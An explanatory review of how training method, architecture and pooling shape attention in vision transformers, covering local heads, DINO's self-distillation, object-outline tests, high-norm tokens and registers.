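Training can vary in more than labels and augmentation. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared ViTs trained with six methods: supervised classification, CLIP, DINO, MoCo, MAE and BEiT. DINO and MoCo match different views of an image. MAE and BEiT predict hidden patches, MAE as pixels and BEiT as entries in a fixed visual vocabulary. The main comparison uses Base models with 16-pixel patches, and the appendix extends it to 20 models of various sizes.

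Attention distance cannot show the direction in which a head attends. Walmer and colleagues therefore shifted every patch's attention map so that the patch itself lay in the centre, then averaged the maps over 5,000 images. Four kinds of local head emerged:

- Strict local heads attend almost entirely to the patch itself.
- Soft local heads attend to a wider neighbourhood around it.
- Axial local heads attend to a neighbourhood stretched along a row, a column or both.
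- Offset local heads attend to a spot next to the patch, always in the same direction.

Judging by their distances, the most local heads in the CutMix experiments were strict. Offset heads come closest to convolution, because they can detect whether an eye is above or below a nose. A soft head treats all directions alike, so it can detect only that the eye is near the nose. Cordonnier and colleagues had used offset heads to build a convolution out of attention, and had seen some in their small trained networks.

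Walmer and colleagues found offset heads in all 20 models, and diagonally offset heads in some of the larger ones. They infer that ViTs need these heads. This is plausible because the heads appear in every model, but a direct test would require removing them and measuring how much performance drops. Offset heads typically occurred only in the first three to six layers of the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models, but also occurred deeper in MAE and BEiT.

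The attention distances also depended on the training method. In all six Base models, the average distance started high and dipped around layers 3 to 6. It then rose again in the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models, whose last layers had only global heads. In MAE and BEiT it stayed lower, and the late layers kept a mixture of local and global heads. Model size and patch size had little effect on these patterns. The dip differs from the steady rise with depth that Dosovitskiy and colleagues described. Raghu and colleagues' main plots could not have shown the dip because they cover only the two lowest and two highest layers.

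The Large and Huge versions of MAE developed offset local heads after training on ImageNet alone, without labels and with random cropping as the only augmentation. The supervised models of the same size had learned no local heads from ImageNet. Even a large model can therefore learn local heads without hundreds of millions of images or CutMix, if the training task rewards the use of local information. In a sense MAE resembles CutMix, since it hides 75% of the patches and the network must work from the rest.

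### Contrastive and masked-image training

In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined this difference between tasks more closely by comparing two Base ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet. One was trained with MoCo, a contrastive method, which teaches the network to give two altered versions of an image similar vectors and different images dissimilar ones. The other was trained with SimMIM, a masked-image method like MAE and BEiT. The contrastive model had much longer attention distances, especially in the later layers.

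It also had nearly the same attention map for every patch. Park and colleagues measured this with normalised mutual information. Let $q$ be the position of the patch asking, with all $N$ positions equally likely, and let $k$ be a position drawn according to that patch's attention weights. The score is

$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}},$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I$ is the information that one position gives about the other. If all patches have the same attention map, knowing $q$ says nothing about $k$ and the score is 0. If every patch attends only to itself, $q$ determines $k$ and the score is 1. Strongly local attention always scores high, because each patch has its own neighbours. The reverse does not hold, since a head that sends every patch's attention to the point opposite the centre also scores 1.

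In the later layers, the contrastive model scored much lower than the masked one. Park and colleagues found the same difference when they compared other contrastive methods (MoCo, DINO and a variant of SimCLR) with masked ones (SimMIM, BEiT and MAE). The difference between MoCo and SimMIM also held in Tiny, Small and Base models.

If all patches attend to the same places in the same proportions, attention adds nearly the same vector to each token. In the contrastive model, the tokens of an image therefore moved together and stayed close, while the averages for different images moved apart. In the masked model, attention changed each token differently and generally spread them out. This connects attention to spatial correspondence, although tokens can differ without describing their own patches.

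Park and colleagues trained one network on both tasks, using a weighted sum of the losses with a weight of 0.2 on the contrastive one. Its attention depended on the query patch in the early layers and became uniform in the later ones. Such combined models classified ImageNet images more accurately than models trained with either method alone, both with a linear classifier on frozen features and after fine-tuning.

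*A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) proves a matching result for a simplified model of images, in which masked reconstruction learns diverse attention patterns while contrastive learning collapses to global ones.

### How the choice of hidden patches changes attention

Masked training probably produces local attention because the pixels next to a gap are usually the best guide to what belongs in it. If so, attention should reach further when the nearest visible pixels are further away. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) measured both distances in a Base-sized Swin transformer trained with SimMIM. Attention distance varied with the masking and was small when hidden pixels were on average 10 to 20 pixels from the nearest visible one. Compared with a supervised Swin, the masked model also kept a mixture of local and more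 distant heads in every layer. Swin's windows limit these attention distances, so they are not comparable with those of an ordinary ViT.

More recently, *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (2025) pre-trained encoders on face images with five masking strategies, keeping the task the same and changing only which patches were hidden. A strategy that left mostly skin and background visible lengthened the attention distances. Another, which kept the visible patches spread evenly over all regions of the face, lengthened them slightly less. This supports the idea that attention reaches as far as the task requires, but faces have an unusually regular layout, and the effect may differ in other photographs.

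### Whether nearby attention gives better local features

Park and colleagues argue that contrastive models are poorly suited to tasks that need a prediction for each part of an image, because their tokens are too alike. In their comparison, masked-image models did better at detecting objects after fine-tuning. Walmer and colleagues tested the features without any fine-tuning and found nearly the opposite. They used the features to match points on two objects of the same kind, such as the same ear on two cats, and to carry an object's outline from the first frame of a video to later frames. The table gives the result for each Base model's best layer.

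| Training method | Heads in the last layers | Matching points found | Video segmentation, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Global | 28.6% | 59 |
| CLIP | Global | 30.7% | 60 |
| DINO | Global | 28.3% | 60 |
| MoCo | Global | 25.9% | 61 |
| MAE | Local and global | 22.7% | 54 |
| BEiT | Local and global | 24.1% | 58 |

The two models that kept local heads in their last layers had the lowest scores on both tasks. Matching one ear with another requires a token to represent what its patch shows, which may take information from the rest of the animal that nearby attention alone does not supply.

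Fine-tuning probably explains much of the disagreement, because it can turn varied but unrefined tokens into useful ones. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues also found that restricting attention to a local area lowered accuracy with frozen features but raised it after fine-tuning. The low scores also do not apply to all masked-image models, since the Large version of BEiT found more matching points than any of the other 19 models that Walmer and colleagues tested.

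## Whether self-supervision makes attention outline objects

In the last layers of a DINO model, almost all patches attend to the same places, and the [CLS] token's attention often outlines an object. Caron and colleagues attributed the outlines to self-supervision, because the same architecture trained with labels gave much weaker ones. Later researchers obtained better outlines from supervised models by changing the architecture, the pooling step or the loss.

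### How DINO trains a network without labels

DINO's student and teacher each end in a small network that turns the final [CLS] vector into 65,536 numbers. A softmax converts these into probabilities, as in a classifier whose classes have no names. Each of the two large crops typically shows more than half of the image, and each small crop shows less than half. DINO resizes the large crops to 224 × 224 pixels and the small ones to 96 × 96, and randomly changes their colours and sharpness. The loss compares the teacher's output for each large crop with the student's outputs for all the other crops.

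Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the outputs of the student and the teacher before the softmax, $V$ the set of all crops, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the large ones. The loss is

$$P_s(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_s(x)}{\tau_s}\right),\qquad P_t(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t(x)-c}{\tau_t}\right),$$

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{x\in\{x_1,x_2\}}\ \sum_{\substack{x'\in V\\ x'\neq x}}\ \sum_k P_t(x)_k\,\log P_s(x')_k .$$

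With two large crops and ten small ones, each image gives 2 × 11 = 22 comparisons.

The two networks could agree perfectly by ignoring the image and always giving the same output. This failure, known as collapse, can take two forms: one of the 65,536 outputs dominates for every image, or all of them are equal. DINO prevents both by centring and sharpening the teacher's output. Centring subtracts $c$, a running average of the teacher's outputs over recent batches. An output that is high for every image also has a high average, so the subtraction removes its advantage. Centring alone would push the probabilities towards equality, and sharpening counteracts this by giving the teacher a lower temperature $\tau_t$ than the student's $\tau_s$. If two outputs differ by 0.1, the higher one is $e^{1}\approx 2.7$ times as probable as the other at the student's temperature of 0.1, and $e^{2.5}\approx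 12$ times as probable at the teacher's initial temperature of 0.04. When Caron and colleagues removed either operation, training collapsed.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, $\theta_t\leftarrow\lambda\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\theta_s$, where $\lambda$ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training. The slow update is important. When the teacher was an exact copy of the current student, a nearest-neighbour classifier on the features reached 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet, which is chance level. A copy of the student from the previous epoch gave 66.6%, and the running average gave 72.8%.

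### Why matching crops might favour objects

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a beach. A large crop contains the whole dog and some sand, while a small one contains only the dog's head. The student has to match the teacher's output for the large crop using only the small one. Information about the dog helps with this, so training should favor a [CLS] token that gathers it from wherever the dog appears.

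But another small crop may contain only sand, and the student has to match the same target from that. The argument therefore also assumes that random crops share the object more often than any particular piece of background. This tends to be true of ImageNet pictures, which usually have one large object near the centre. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) likewise describes matching small and large crops as well suited to images with one dominant object.

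### The mask test

Caron and colleagues compared the outlines with hand-drawn object masks from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs. They kept the highest-weighted patches that together held 60% of the last layer's [CLS] attention. They measured the match by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of patches in both the kept set and the object, divided by the number in either.

Suppose the three highest weights are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The first two add up to only 0.50, so the test keeps all three, which hold 0.65. If the object covers four patches and two of the kept patches lie on it, the overlap is

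$$\frac{2}{3+4-2}=\frac25 .$$

The threshold can change this score considerably. If the next two weights are 0.10 and 0.08, a threshold of 80% keeps five patches. The overlap rises to 4/5 if both extra patches lie on the object and falls to 2/7 if neither does. The main text of the DINO paper gives the threshold as 60%, but its appendix gives 80% for the same scores, so one is presumably a mistake.

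The table gives the results, multiplied by 100, for the Small ViT with 16-pixel patches. MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV are other self-supervised methods that match different views of an image.

| Training | Overlap with object masks |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 |
| Supervised | 27.3 |
| DINO | 45.9 |
| DINO without small crops | 45.1 |
| MoCo-v2 | 46.3 |
| BYOL | 47.8 |
| SwAV | 46.8 |

Random weights score well above zero because a map unrelated to the object still overlaps with it by chance. If the kept patches cover a share $s$ of the image and the object covers a share $f$, the expected overlap is roughly $fs/(f+s-fs)$. When attention is nearly uniform, 60% of it covers about 60% of the patches, so $s\approx 0.6$. For an object that fills a quarter of the image, the expected overlap is then $0.15/0.70\approx 0.21$. The supervised model is therefore only slightly better than chance.

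The scores are for the best of the model's six heads, so they show that at least one head outlines objects well, but a typical head may do worse. Without a mask to compare against, a user would not know which head to choose. The supervised model's score is also for its best head, so this selection alone does not explain the gap.

The table also rules out small crops as the main cause, since removing them lowered the overlap by only 0.8 points, although it lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy from 72.8% to 67.9%. Neither the running-average teacher nor DINO's loss is essential, because SwAV has no such teacher, and MoCo-v2 and BYOL use different losses. All four methods match views of the same image without labels. DINO without small crops still matches two different large crops, so these results don't rule out the broader idea that shared content favours objects.

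The gap between supervised and self-supervised models is much smaller in the patch tokens than in the attention maps. Caron and colleagues used the tokens to carry object masks from one video frame to the next, without further training. With 8-pixel patches, a supervised Small model scored 66.0 out of 100 and DINO scored 69.9. On the mask test for attention maps, the scores were 23.7 and 44.7. Patch tokens can therefore contain information about where objects are even when the attention map is poor.

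### Outlines from a supervised model with a different architecture

Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, challenged the idea that attention needs self-supervision to outline objects. They trained CRATE, a transformer-like network whose design starts from a mathematical goal. They assumed that tokens lie close to a few low-dimensional subspaces, so that a small set of numbers can describe each token. Each layer takes an approximate step towards that structure, then makes the tokens sparse, meaning that many of their entries are zero.

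A CRATE attention head uses a single matrix $U$ for queries, keys and values instead of three separate ones. If the rows of $Z$ are the tokens and $P=ZU$, the head computes, apart from scaling,

$$\mathrm{softmax}(PP^{\top})\,P .$$

In CRATE, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their projections, which measures their similarity in that head's subspace. In an ordinary head, a token can attend strongly to tokens quite unlike itself. CRATE's attention draws similar tokens together, which could plausibly group the patches of one object. A sparsifying step replaces the MLP.

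Yu and colleagues trained CRATE and ordinary ViTs to classify the 14 million labelled images of ImageNet-21k, using the same optimiser and number of epochs. They compared the best head's attention map with the PASCAL VOC masks and also tested published DINO models.

| Model, with 8-pixel patches | Training | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Supervised | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| CRATE | Supervised | 23.9 | 23.6 |
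| ViT | DINO | 27.0 | 27.3 |

These scores are much lower than those of Caron and colleagues because this test keeps the top 60% of patches instead of the patches that hold 60% of the attention. An object that covers 20% of the image can therefore score at most 0.20/0.60, or 33%, even if all its patches rank highest. On this test, CRATE closed about three quarters of the gap between supervised and DINO models at the Small size and just over half at the Base size.

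Yu and colleagues also replaced the two components separately in the Small model. Replacing only the MLP raised the overlap from 14.1 to 18.4, and replacing only the attention raised it to 22.0, so most of the improvement came with the shared matrix. All four versions used the same training setup, so the results are good evidence that architecture alone can change how well supervised attention outlines objects.

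However, the comparison does not hold model size constant, since CRATE-Base has 39 million parameters and the ViT has 103 million. CRATE-Base was also less accurate after fine-tuning on ImageNet, at 79.5% against 85.8%. The shared matrix limits what attention can compute, which may partly explain the clearer outlines.

CRATE was further behind DINO when Yu and colleagues looked for objects by grouping patches with similar internal features. On the COCO dataset, the Small CRATE had an average precision of 1.1 out of 100 for object boxes, compared with 2.4 for DINO and 0.0 for the supervised ViT. In the experiment that changed the components separately, the shared matrix without the sparsifying step scored only 0.2. The shared matrix improved the attention maps much more than this grouping.

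### Outlines from a different pooling step

*Keep It SimPool* (Psomas, Kakogeorgiou and colleagues, 2023) changes only how the network combines its patch tokens into one vector. In an ordinary ViT, [CLS] collects information in every layer, so the last attention map shows only the final stage of that process. SimPool removes [CLS] and adds a single attention step after the last layer.

This step starts from the average $\bar x$ of the final patch tokens $x_j$ and uses it to produce the query. Leaving out a normalisation of the tokens, the weights and the pooled vector are

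$$a_j=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Kx_j)\cdot(W_Q\bar x)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad u=\Big(\sum_j a_j\,v_j^{\gamma}\Big)^{1/\gamma} .$$

The values $v_j$ are the tokens, shifted so that no entry is negative. The powers apply to each entry separately. With $\gamma=1$, the result is an ordinary weighted average. Psomas and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1.25 for transformers, which gives large entries slightly more influence.

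They trained Small ViTs on ImageNet for 100 epochs with each pooling method, once with labels and once with DINO. They then drew a box from each attention map and measured how well it matched the box around the object. CUB is a dataset of bird photographs.

| Training | Pooling | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | [CLS] | 53.6 | 63.1 |
| Supervised | SimPool | 64.4 | 77.9 |
| DINO | [CLS] | 62.0 | 82.7 |
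| DINO | SimPool | 66.1 | 86.1 |

This design compares the effects of pooling and training. On ImageNet, DINO's advantage over supervised training was 8.4 points with [CLS] but only 1.7 with SimPool, and the supervised model with SimPool did better than the DINO model with [CLS]. On CUB, DINO's advantage shrank from 19.6 points to 8.2. Pooling therefore accounts for much of the apparent effect of self-supervision, but not all of it.

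Boxes are a coarser measure than masks, since a compact blob in the right place can produce a good box without following the object's edges. Psomas and colleagues also averaged the [CLS] maps across all heads, which could hide one good head, whereas SimPool has only one map. But averaging is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In a separate test on PASCAL VOC 2012 with DINO models, they used the best [CLS] head, which located an object in 31.0% of images, compared with 56.2% for SimPool. With patch features instead of attention maps, the scores were 59.4% for [CLS] and 65.0% for SimPool, so again the maps changed more than the features.

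One possible explanation is that all information about the image must pass through SimPool's single map, so training directly rewards weights that pick out useful patches. A [CLS] token can collect the same information in earlier layers, so the last map has less influence on the result. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DINO produces outlines with an ordinary [CLS] token. Psomas and colleagues leave open why [CLS] attention performs poorly under supervision.

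The difference grew during training. After 20 epochs, the supervised model with [CLS] scored 62.4 on CUB and the DINO model scored 65.5. Over the next 80 epochs, the supervised model gained less than a point, while the DINO model gained 17. Comparing models after short training could therefore miss most of the effect.

### Outlines from an added training term

A more direct method is to reward attention maps for being compact. Peruzzo, Sangineto and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers*, added such a term to supervised training. For each head in the last layer, they take the scores between [CLS] and the patches, subtract their mean and set negative results to zero. They then group the remaining patches into connected regions, counting patches that touch at a side or corner as connected. If $P_j$ is the share of the remaining score in region $j$,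 the spatial entropy and the full loss are

$$H=-\sum_j P_j\ln P_j,\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+0.01\,\bar H,$$

where $\bar H$ is the average over heads. One region gives an entropy of 0, two equal regions give $\ln 2\approx0.69$, and ten equal regions give 2.30. If one of two regions holds 90% of the score, the entropy is 0.33. The term thus penalises attention scattered over many small regions.

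Peruzzo and colleagues use the scores before the softmax because using the attention weights themselves led to a trivial solution. Training enlarged the queries and keys until one patch received nearly all the attention, which gives an entropy of 0 without outlining an object.

On PASCAL VOC, with the best head and the threshold at 60% of the attention, the method raised the overlap of a supervised Small ViT from 19.2 to 31.2. This is a large improvement but well short of the 45.9 that Caron and colleagues reported for DINO. However, their supervised baseline was 27.3, 8 points higher than the 19.2 here, even though both papers describe the same test and model size. Differences of this size between papers are therefore weak evidence about the methods.

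The full method also removes the residual connection around the last layer's attention and the normalisation that follows it. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the added term alone raised accuracy from 74.2% to 74.8%, the removals alone raised it to 75.7%, and both together raised it to 76.7%. The mask scores are for the full method, so they do not separate the effect of the added term from that of the removals.

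A compact attention map also need not cover an object, since a single region of sky would have an entropy of 0. The classification loss has to steer the region towards something useful. The experiment shows that supervised training is compatible with object-like maps, but it does little to explain why DINO produces them without an entropy term. Peruzzo and colleagues regard that question as unanswered.

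### How the maps differ across recent models

Nozawa and colleagues compared published Large models on PASCAL VOC and on ImageNet photographs with object masks. They averaged the last layer's [CLS] attention maps over all heads and kept the patches with attention above the map's mean, so they didn't use the masks to choose a head. The table also includes DINOv2 models that they trained from scratch on ImageNet.

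| Model | Training images | ImageNet masks | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | ImageNet, with labels | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million, no labels | 52.4 | 52.8 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 142 million, no labels | 53.7 | 55.5 |
| DINOv2 | ImageNet, no labels | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers | ImageNet, no labels | 63.7 | 58.1 |

The four published models differ in training data as well as in method, and DeiT III has larger patches than the others. A closer comparison is between DeiT III and the DINOv2 model trained without registers, since both are Large models with 16-pixel patches trained on ImageNet. DINOv2 still scored 13.7 points higher on the ImageNet masks and 11.7 points higher on PASCAL VOC. These results suggest that self-supervision has an effect in much larger models than the original DINO test covered. But the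 two models also differ in augmentation and training length, and DINOv2 has a patch-level loss that the original DINO lacks.

More data and larger models did not reliably improve the outlines. With registers, the model trained on ImageNet outperformed the published one trained on 142 million images, although the published model's slightly smaller patches complicate the comparison. Among the models trained on ImageNet with registers, Base scored 62.2 on PASCAL VOC, Large 58.1 and giant 58.3. When Nozawa and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier to segment images from the patch tokens, Large did better than Base.

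They also found that DINOv2's heads resemble each other. Most heads concentrate on the centre when their attention is averaged over the ImageNet validation images. In a photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, all 16 heads attended at least partly to the box, perhaps because some of it was visible near the centre. This complicates the mask tests, because a random network's score does not account for the advantage of favouring the centre.

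To make the heads more varied, Nozawa and colleagues added two losses to DINOv2. Both choose a random box in the image and use only the five heads that attend most to a particular area:

- In the inside-focus loss, the teacher receives the contents of the box as a separate crop. The student receives the whole image but uses only the heads that attend most to the box.
- In the outside-focus loss, the teacher receives the image with the box masked. The student again receives the whole image but uses only the heads that attend most to the area outside the box.

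With registers, the two losses together raised the overlap on PASCAL VOC from 58.1 to 60.7, while neither alone changed it by more than 0.3 points. Without registers, the two together raised it from 49.7 to 59.6. Individual attention heads became more concentrated and covered different parts of the image. Although the outlines improved, nearest-neighbour classification accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.7% to 80.3%.

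These experiments change the training objective while keeping the architecture and dataset the same. They show that the objective can affect the outlines, although both versions are self-supervised and the added losses require more computation. The heads also specialise by position in the image, which is different from each head finding a separate object.

### What the evidence says about the cause

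In an ordinary ViT with a [CLS] token, attention outlines objects much better after self-supervised training than after supervised training. This holds across several view-matching methods and in the later comparison of Large models. But CRATE, SimPool and the spatial entropy method all improve the maps of supervised models, so self-supervision is not necessary for improvement. SimPool is the strongest evidence that self-supervision is not the only cause, because changing the pooling removed most of DINO's advantage on ImageNet.

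Caron and colleagues suggest that labels reduce the rich content of an image to a single concept. A classifier may need only a few informative patches, such as a dog's face, and could ignore the rest of the animal. Matching views might require more of the image's content. The supervised ViTs of Yu and colleagues still produced poor maps after training on 21,841 classes, which suggests that the number of labels is not the main limit. Even that many labels may leave out much of what a view-matching task captures.

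Augmentation is another possible cause. DeiT's supervised recipe includes CutMix, which could spread attention beyond a single object. But CutMix is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues used only resizing, central cropping and flips in supervised training, and their ordinary ViTs still scored far below DINO. The random crops and colour changes of self-supervised training could still help, and the supervised models in these comparisons did not receive the same set of views.

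A controlled experiment would vary the objective, pooling and augmentation independently:

| Factor | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Predict the label | Match the teacher, as in DINO |
| Pooling | [CLS] | SimPool |
| Augmentation | DINO's crops and colour changes | A supervised recipe with CutMix |

This gives eight combinations. Psomas and colleagues tested each training objective with each pooling method, but their DINO models also received small crops that the supervised models did not. In the new experiment, a supervised model with DINO's augmentation would learn to predict the image's label from every crop, large or small. For a DINO model with CutMix, the target for the combined image could be the average of the teacher's outputs for the two source images, weighted by the area each occupies.

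All eight models should have the same architecture apart from pooling, the same training images and the same number of processed crops. Training each model several times would show how much the results vary by chance. The mask test should use a fixed threshold and a central blob as a baseline, with the best head chosen on separate images. This would measure how well attention outlines objects, but a different test is needed to determine whether the maps explain the model's output.

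If the objective is the main cause, DINO should keep its advantage under both pooling methods and both kinds of augmentation. If pooling matters most, that advantage should largely disappear with SimPool under either kind of augmentation. If augmentation is the cause, a supervised [CLS] model trained on DINO's crops should produce outlines close to DINO's, and DINO's own maps should get worse with CutMix. A mixed result is quite likely, because DINO's advantage with SimPool was small on ImageNet but still 8 points on CUB. Repeating the eight runs with CRATE's shared matrix would show whether its benefit adds to that of self-supervision or replaces it.

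## Whether patch features still describe their own patch in large models

An attention map can outline an object even if some of the patch tokens under it no longer describe their own patches. Researchers discovered this problem in DINOv2, the successor to DINO. DINOv2's features work very well for segmentation and depth estimation but poorly with LOST, an algorithm that finds objects by comparing an image's patch features with each other. On PASCAL VOC 2007, LOST drew a correct box in 61.9% of images with DINO and 35.3% with a Large DINOv2 model. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced the failure to a small group of abnormal patch tokens.

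### High-norm tokens

In the giant DINOv2 model, most patch tokens leave the last layer with a norm (vector length) below 100, but a separate group has much higher norms. The original DINO has no such group. Using a cutoff of 150, Darcet and colleagues found that 2.37% of DINOv2's tokens had high norms, or about six of the 256 patches in a 224-pixel image.

The high-norm tokens diverge from the others around layer 15 of 40, and they appear only after the first third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them. But OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and the supervised DeiT III had them at Base size too, so whether they appear also depends on the training method.

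These tokens mostly sit on plain background, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. To find out what they contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens from the giant model.

| What the linear model predicts | Ordinary token | High-norm token | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | not tested |
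| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Plain patches should be easy to reconstruct, so the higher pixel error for high-norm tokens is good evidence that they have lost local content. They still predict position far better than chance, though this may be partly because they tend to lie near the border. The aircraft and car results show that they hold much more information about the whole image than ordinary tokens do. On ImageNet the gap is only 3 points, because ordinary tokens also hold enough global information to predict the class fairly well.

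Darcet and colleagues' hypothesis is that large, well-trained models learn which patches are redundant and reuse their tokens to store and process global information.

### Trained registers

If the network needs somewhere to store global information, extra tokens could hold it. Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 from scratch with and without extra input tokens called registers. Registers start as learned vectors and take part in attention like any other token. With registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three models.

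In DINOv2, the registers took over the high norms and the global content. A classifier identified aircraft from a register with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% it reached with the high-norm tokens of a model without registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. Darcet and colleagues used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

Registers raised LOST's score on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT III, but the score for OpenCLIP fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. For OpenCLIP, LOST used the value vectors from attention, and the value matrix seems to filter out the abnormal part of the tokens even without registers.

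The gains in segmentation were much smaller. A linear classifier on DINOv2's patch tokens improved from 46.6 to 47.9 on ADE20K, and the other two models gained at most 0.2. Such small gains are plausible because registers repair only a few tokens. Position could be predicted with 66.3% accuracy from ordinary patch tokens in a model without registers, and with 65.8% accuracy from patch tokens in a model with them. LOST compares every patch with every other, so a few abnormal tokens can distort its results, whereas a linear classifier labels each patch separately.

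### The 2026 reassessment

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, tested five claims from the original paper on a wider range of models, including Swin and PVT, two transformers that shrink the patch grid in stages.

| Claim | Where it held | Where it did not, or remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts are high-norm tokens | DINOv2-giant | Attention maps of DINOv2-Large |
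| Large models develop high-norm tokens | DINOv2-giant, DeiT III-Huge, OpenCLIP-Huge and giant | Smaller models such as DeiT III-Small and OpenCLIP-Base have them too |
| They lie where neighbouring patches look alike | DINOv2-giant, DeiT III-Medium, OpenCLIP-Base | Weak in Swin-Small, absent in PVT-b2 |
| They hold less local and more global information | DINOv2-giant; partly in DeiT III-Medium and OpenCLIP-Base | Mixed in Swin-Small, largely reversed in PVT-b2 |
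| Registers remove artefacts without lowering accuracy | DINOv2 | Untested elsewhere, for lack of public models with registers |

The first claim failed because in DINOv2-Large, [CLS] can attend very strongly to a patch whose final token has an ordinary norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that strong attention and high norms are separate phenomena, but they compared the two using only last-layer norms. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) found that the highest norms in DINOv2-Large drop in that layer, and used the layer before it to identify abnormal tokens. Some of the patches that attract attention may therefore have had high norms one layer earlier.

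For the fourth claim, Baxevanakis and colleagues labelled the top 2% of tokens in each model as high-norm. Each cell below gives the number for ordinary tokens, then the number for high-norm tokens.

| Model | Position accuracy | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant | 45.5%, 7.6% | 337, 926 | 50.0%, 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-Base | 6.8%, 8.2% | 573, 984 | 59.2%, 69.5% |
| DeiT III-Medium | 7.5%, 7.1% | 801, 1,506 | 69.2%, 79.0% |
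| DINOv2-Small | 28.1%, 19.2% | 383, 522 | 55.6%, 57.0% |
| Swin-Small | 19.4%, 13.4% | 3,945, 3,687 | 74.1%, 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8%, 100% | 3,826, 5,132 | 69.3%, 63.5% |

The pixel and classification results support the claim in the first three models, but the position results clearly support it only in DINOv2-giant. Baxevanakis and colleagues also count OpenCLIP-Base as support, but its high-norm tokens did slightly better on accuracy, the measure they say they prioritise, and worse only on average distance from the true position. DINOv2-Small is a control because it has no separate high-norm group, and the top 2% of its tokens by norm classify images hardly better than the rest.

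PVT's perfect position score may be a result of its small final grid. The grid has only 49 tokens, so the top 2% amounts to about one per image. If that token is always in the same place, a predictor can get every answer right by always predicting that place. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead credit the convolutions in PVT's design, which preserve spatial information.

Registers improved DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points at all four model sizes. The Small and Base models gained 0.5 and 0.4 points, although their feature maps had no clear artefacts to remove. Something other than artefact removal therefore probably caused the gain, at least at those sizes.

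By contrast, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, used sparse autoencoders and found that high-norm tokens contain mostly texture and background rather than global information. However, they took the top 2.37% of tokens by norm from layer 8 of DINOv2-Small, a model without a distinct high-norm group at its output, so their result may describe ordinary tokens with somewhat higher norms than the rest.

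### The neurons that create high-norm tokens

To find the step that produces these tokens, Jiang and colleagues tracked the highest patch norm through each network over 1,000 images. It jumped at the MLP of layer 6 in OpenCLIP-Base and at the MLP of layer 17 in DINOv2-Large. Fewer than 10 hidden neurons in OpenCLIP's MLP and fewer than 25 in DINOv2's were strongly active at the high-norm positions. The same neurons were active in image after image.

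Jiang and colleagues found such "register neurons" automatically by averaging each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions in many images. They searched the layers up to where high norms emerge and kept the neurons with the highest averages, 10 for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2.

They then added one untrained token $r$, initially all zeros, to the input of a finished model. Let $a_{n,p}$ be the activation of register neuron $n$ at token $p$. During each forward pass, they replaced the activations with

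$$a'_{n,r}=\max_p a_{n,p},\qquad a'_{n,p}=0\ \text{ for all } p\neq r .$$

After the edit, a register neuron with an activation of 9 at one sky patch and 7 at another has 9 at the added token and 0 at both patches. The high norm appears on the added token, and the patches keep ordinary norms. Jiang and colleagues found that the same edit to randomly chosen neurons did not move the high norms, even when they gave those neurons the activations of register neurons.

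Setting the register neurons to zero lowered OpenCLIP-Base's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20% when the model matched images to class names without further training. Moving their activations to the added token instead left accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. Accuracy evidently depends on the high activations, but they do not have to be on an image patch.

The table compares three versions of DINOv2-Large.

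| Version | Segmentation, ADE20K | Depth error | LOST, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2% |
| Four trained registers | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2% |
| One test-time register | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8% |

The test-time register provides most of the benefits of trained registers without retraining. It also holds global information. A linear classifier on this token reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as on the original high-norm tokens, while one on a central patch token reached 73.3%. Adding the test-time register barely changed OpenCLIP's LOST score, as was the case with trained registers.

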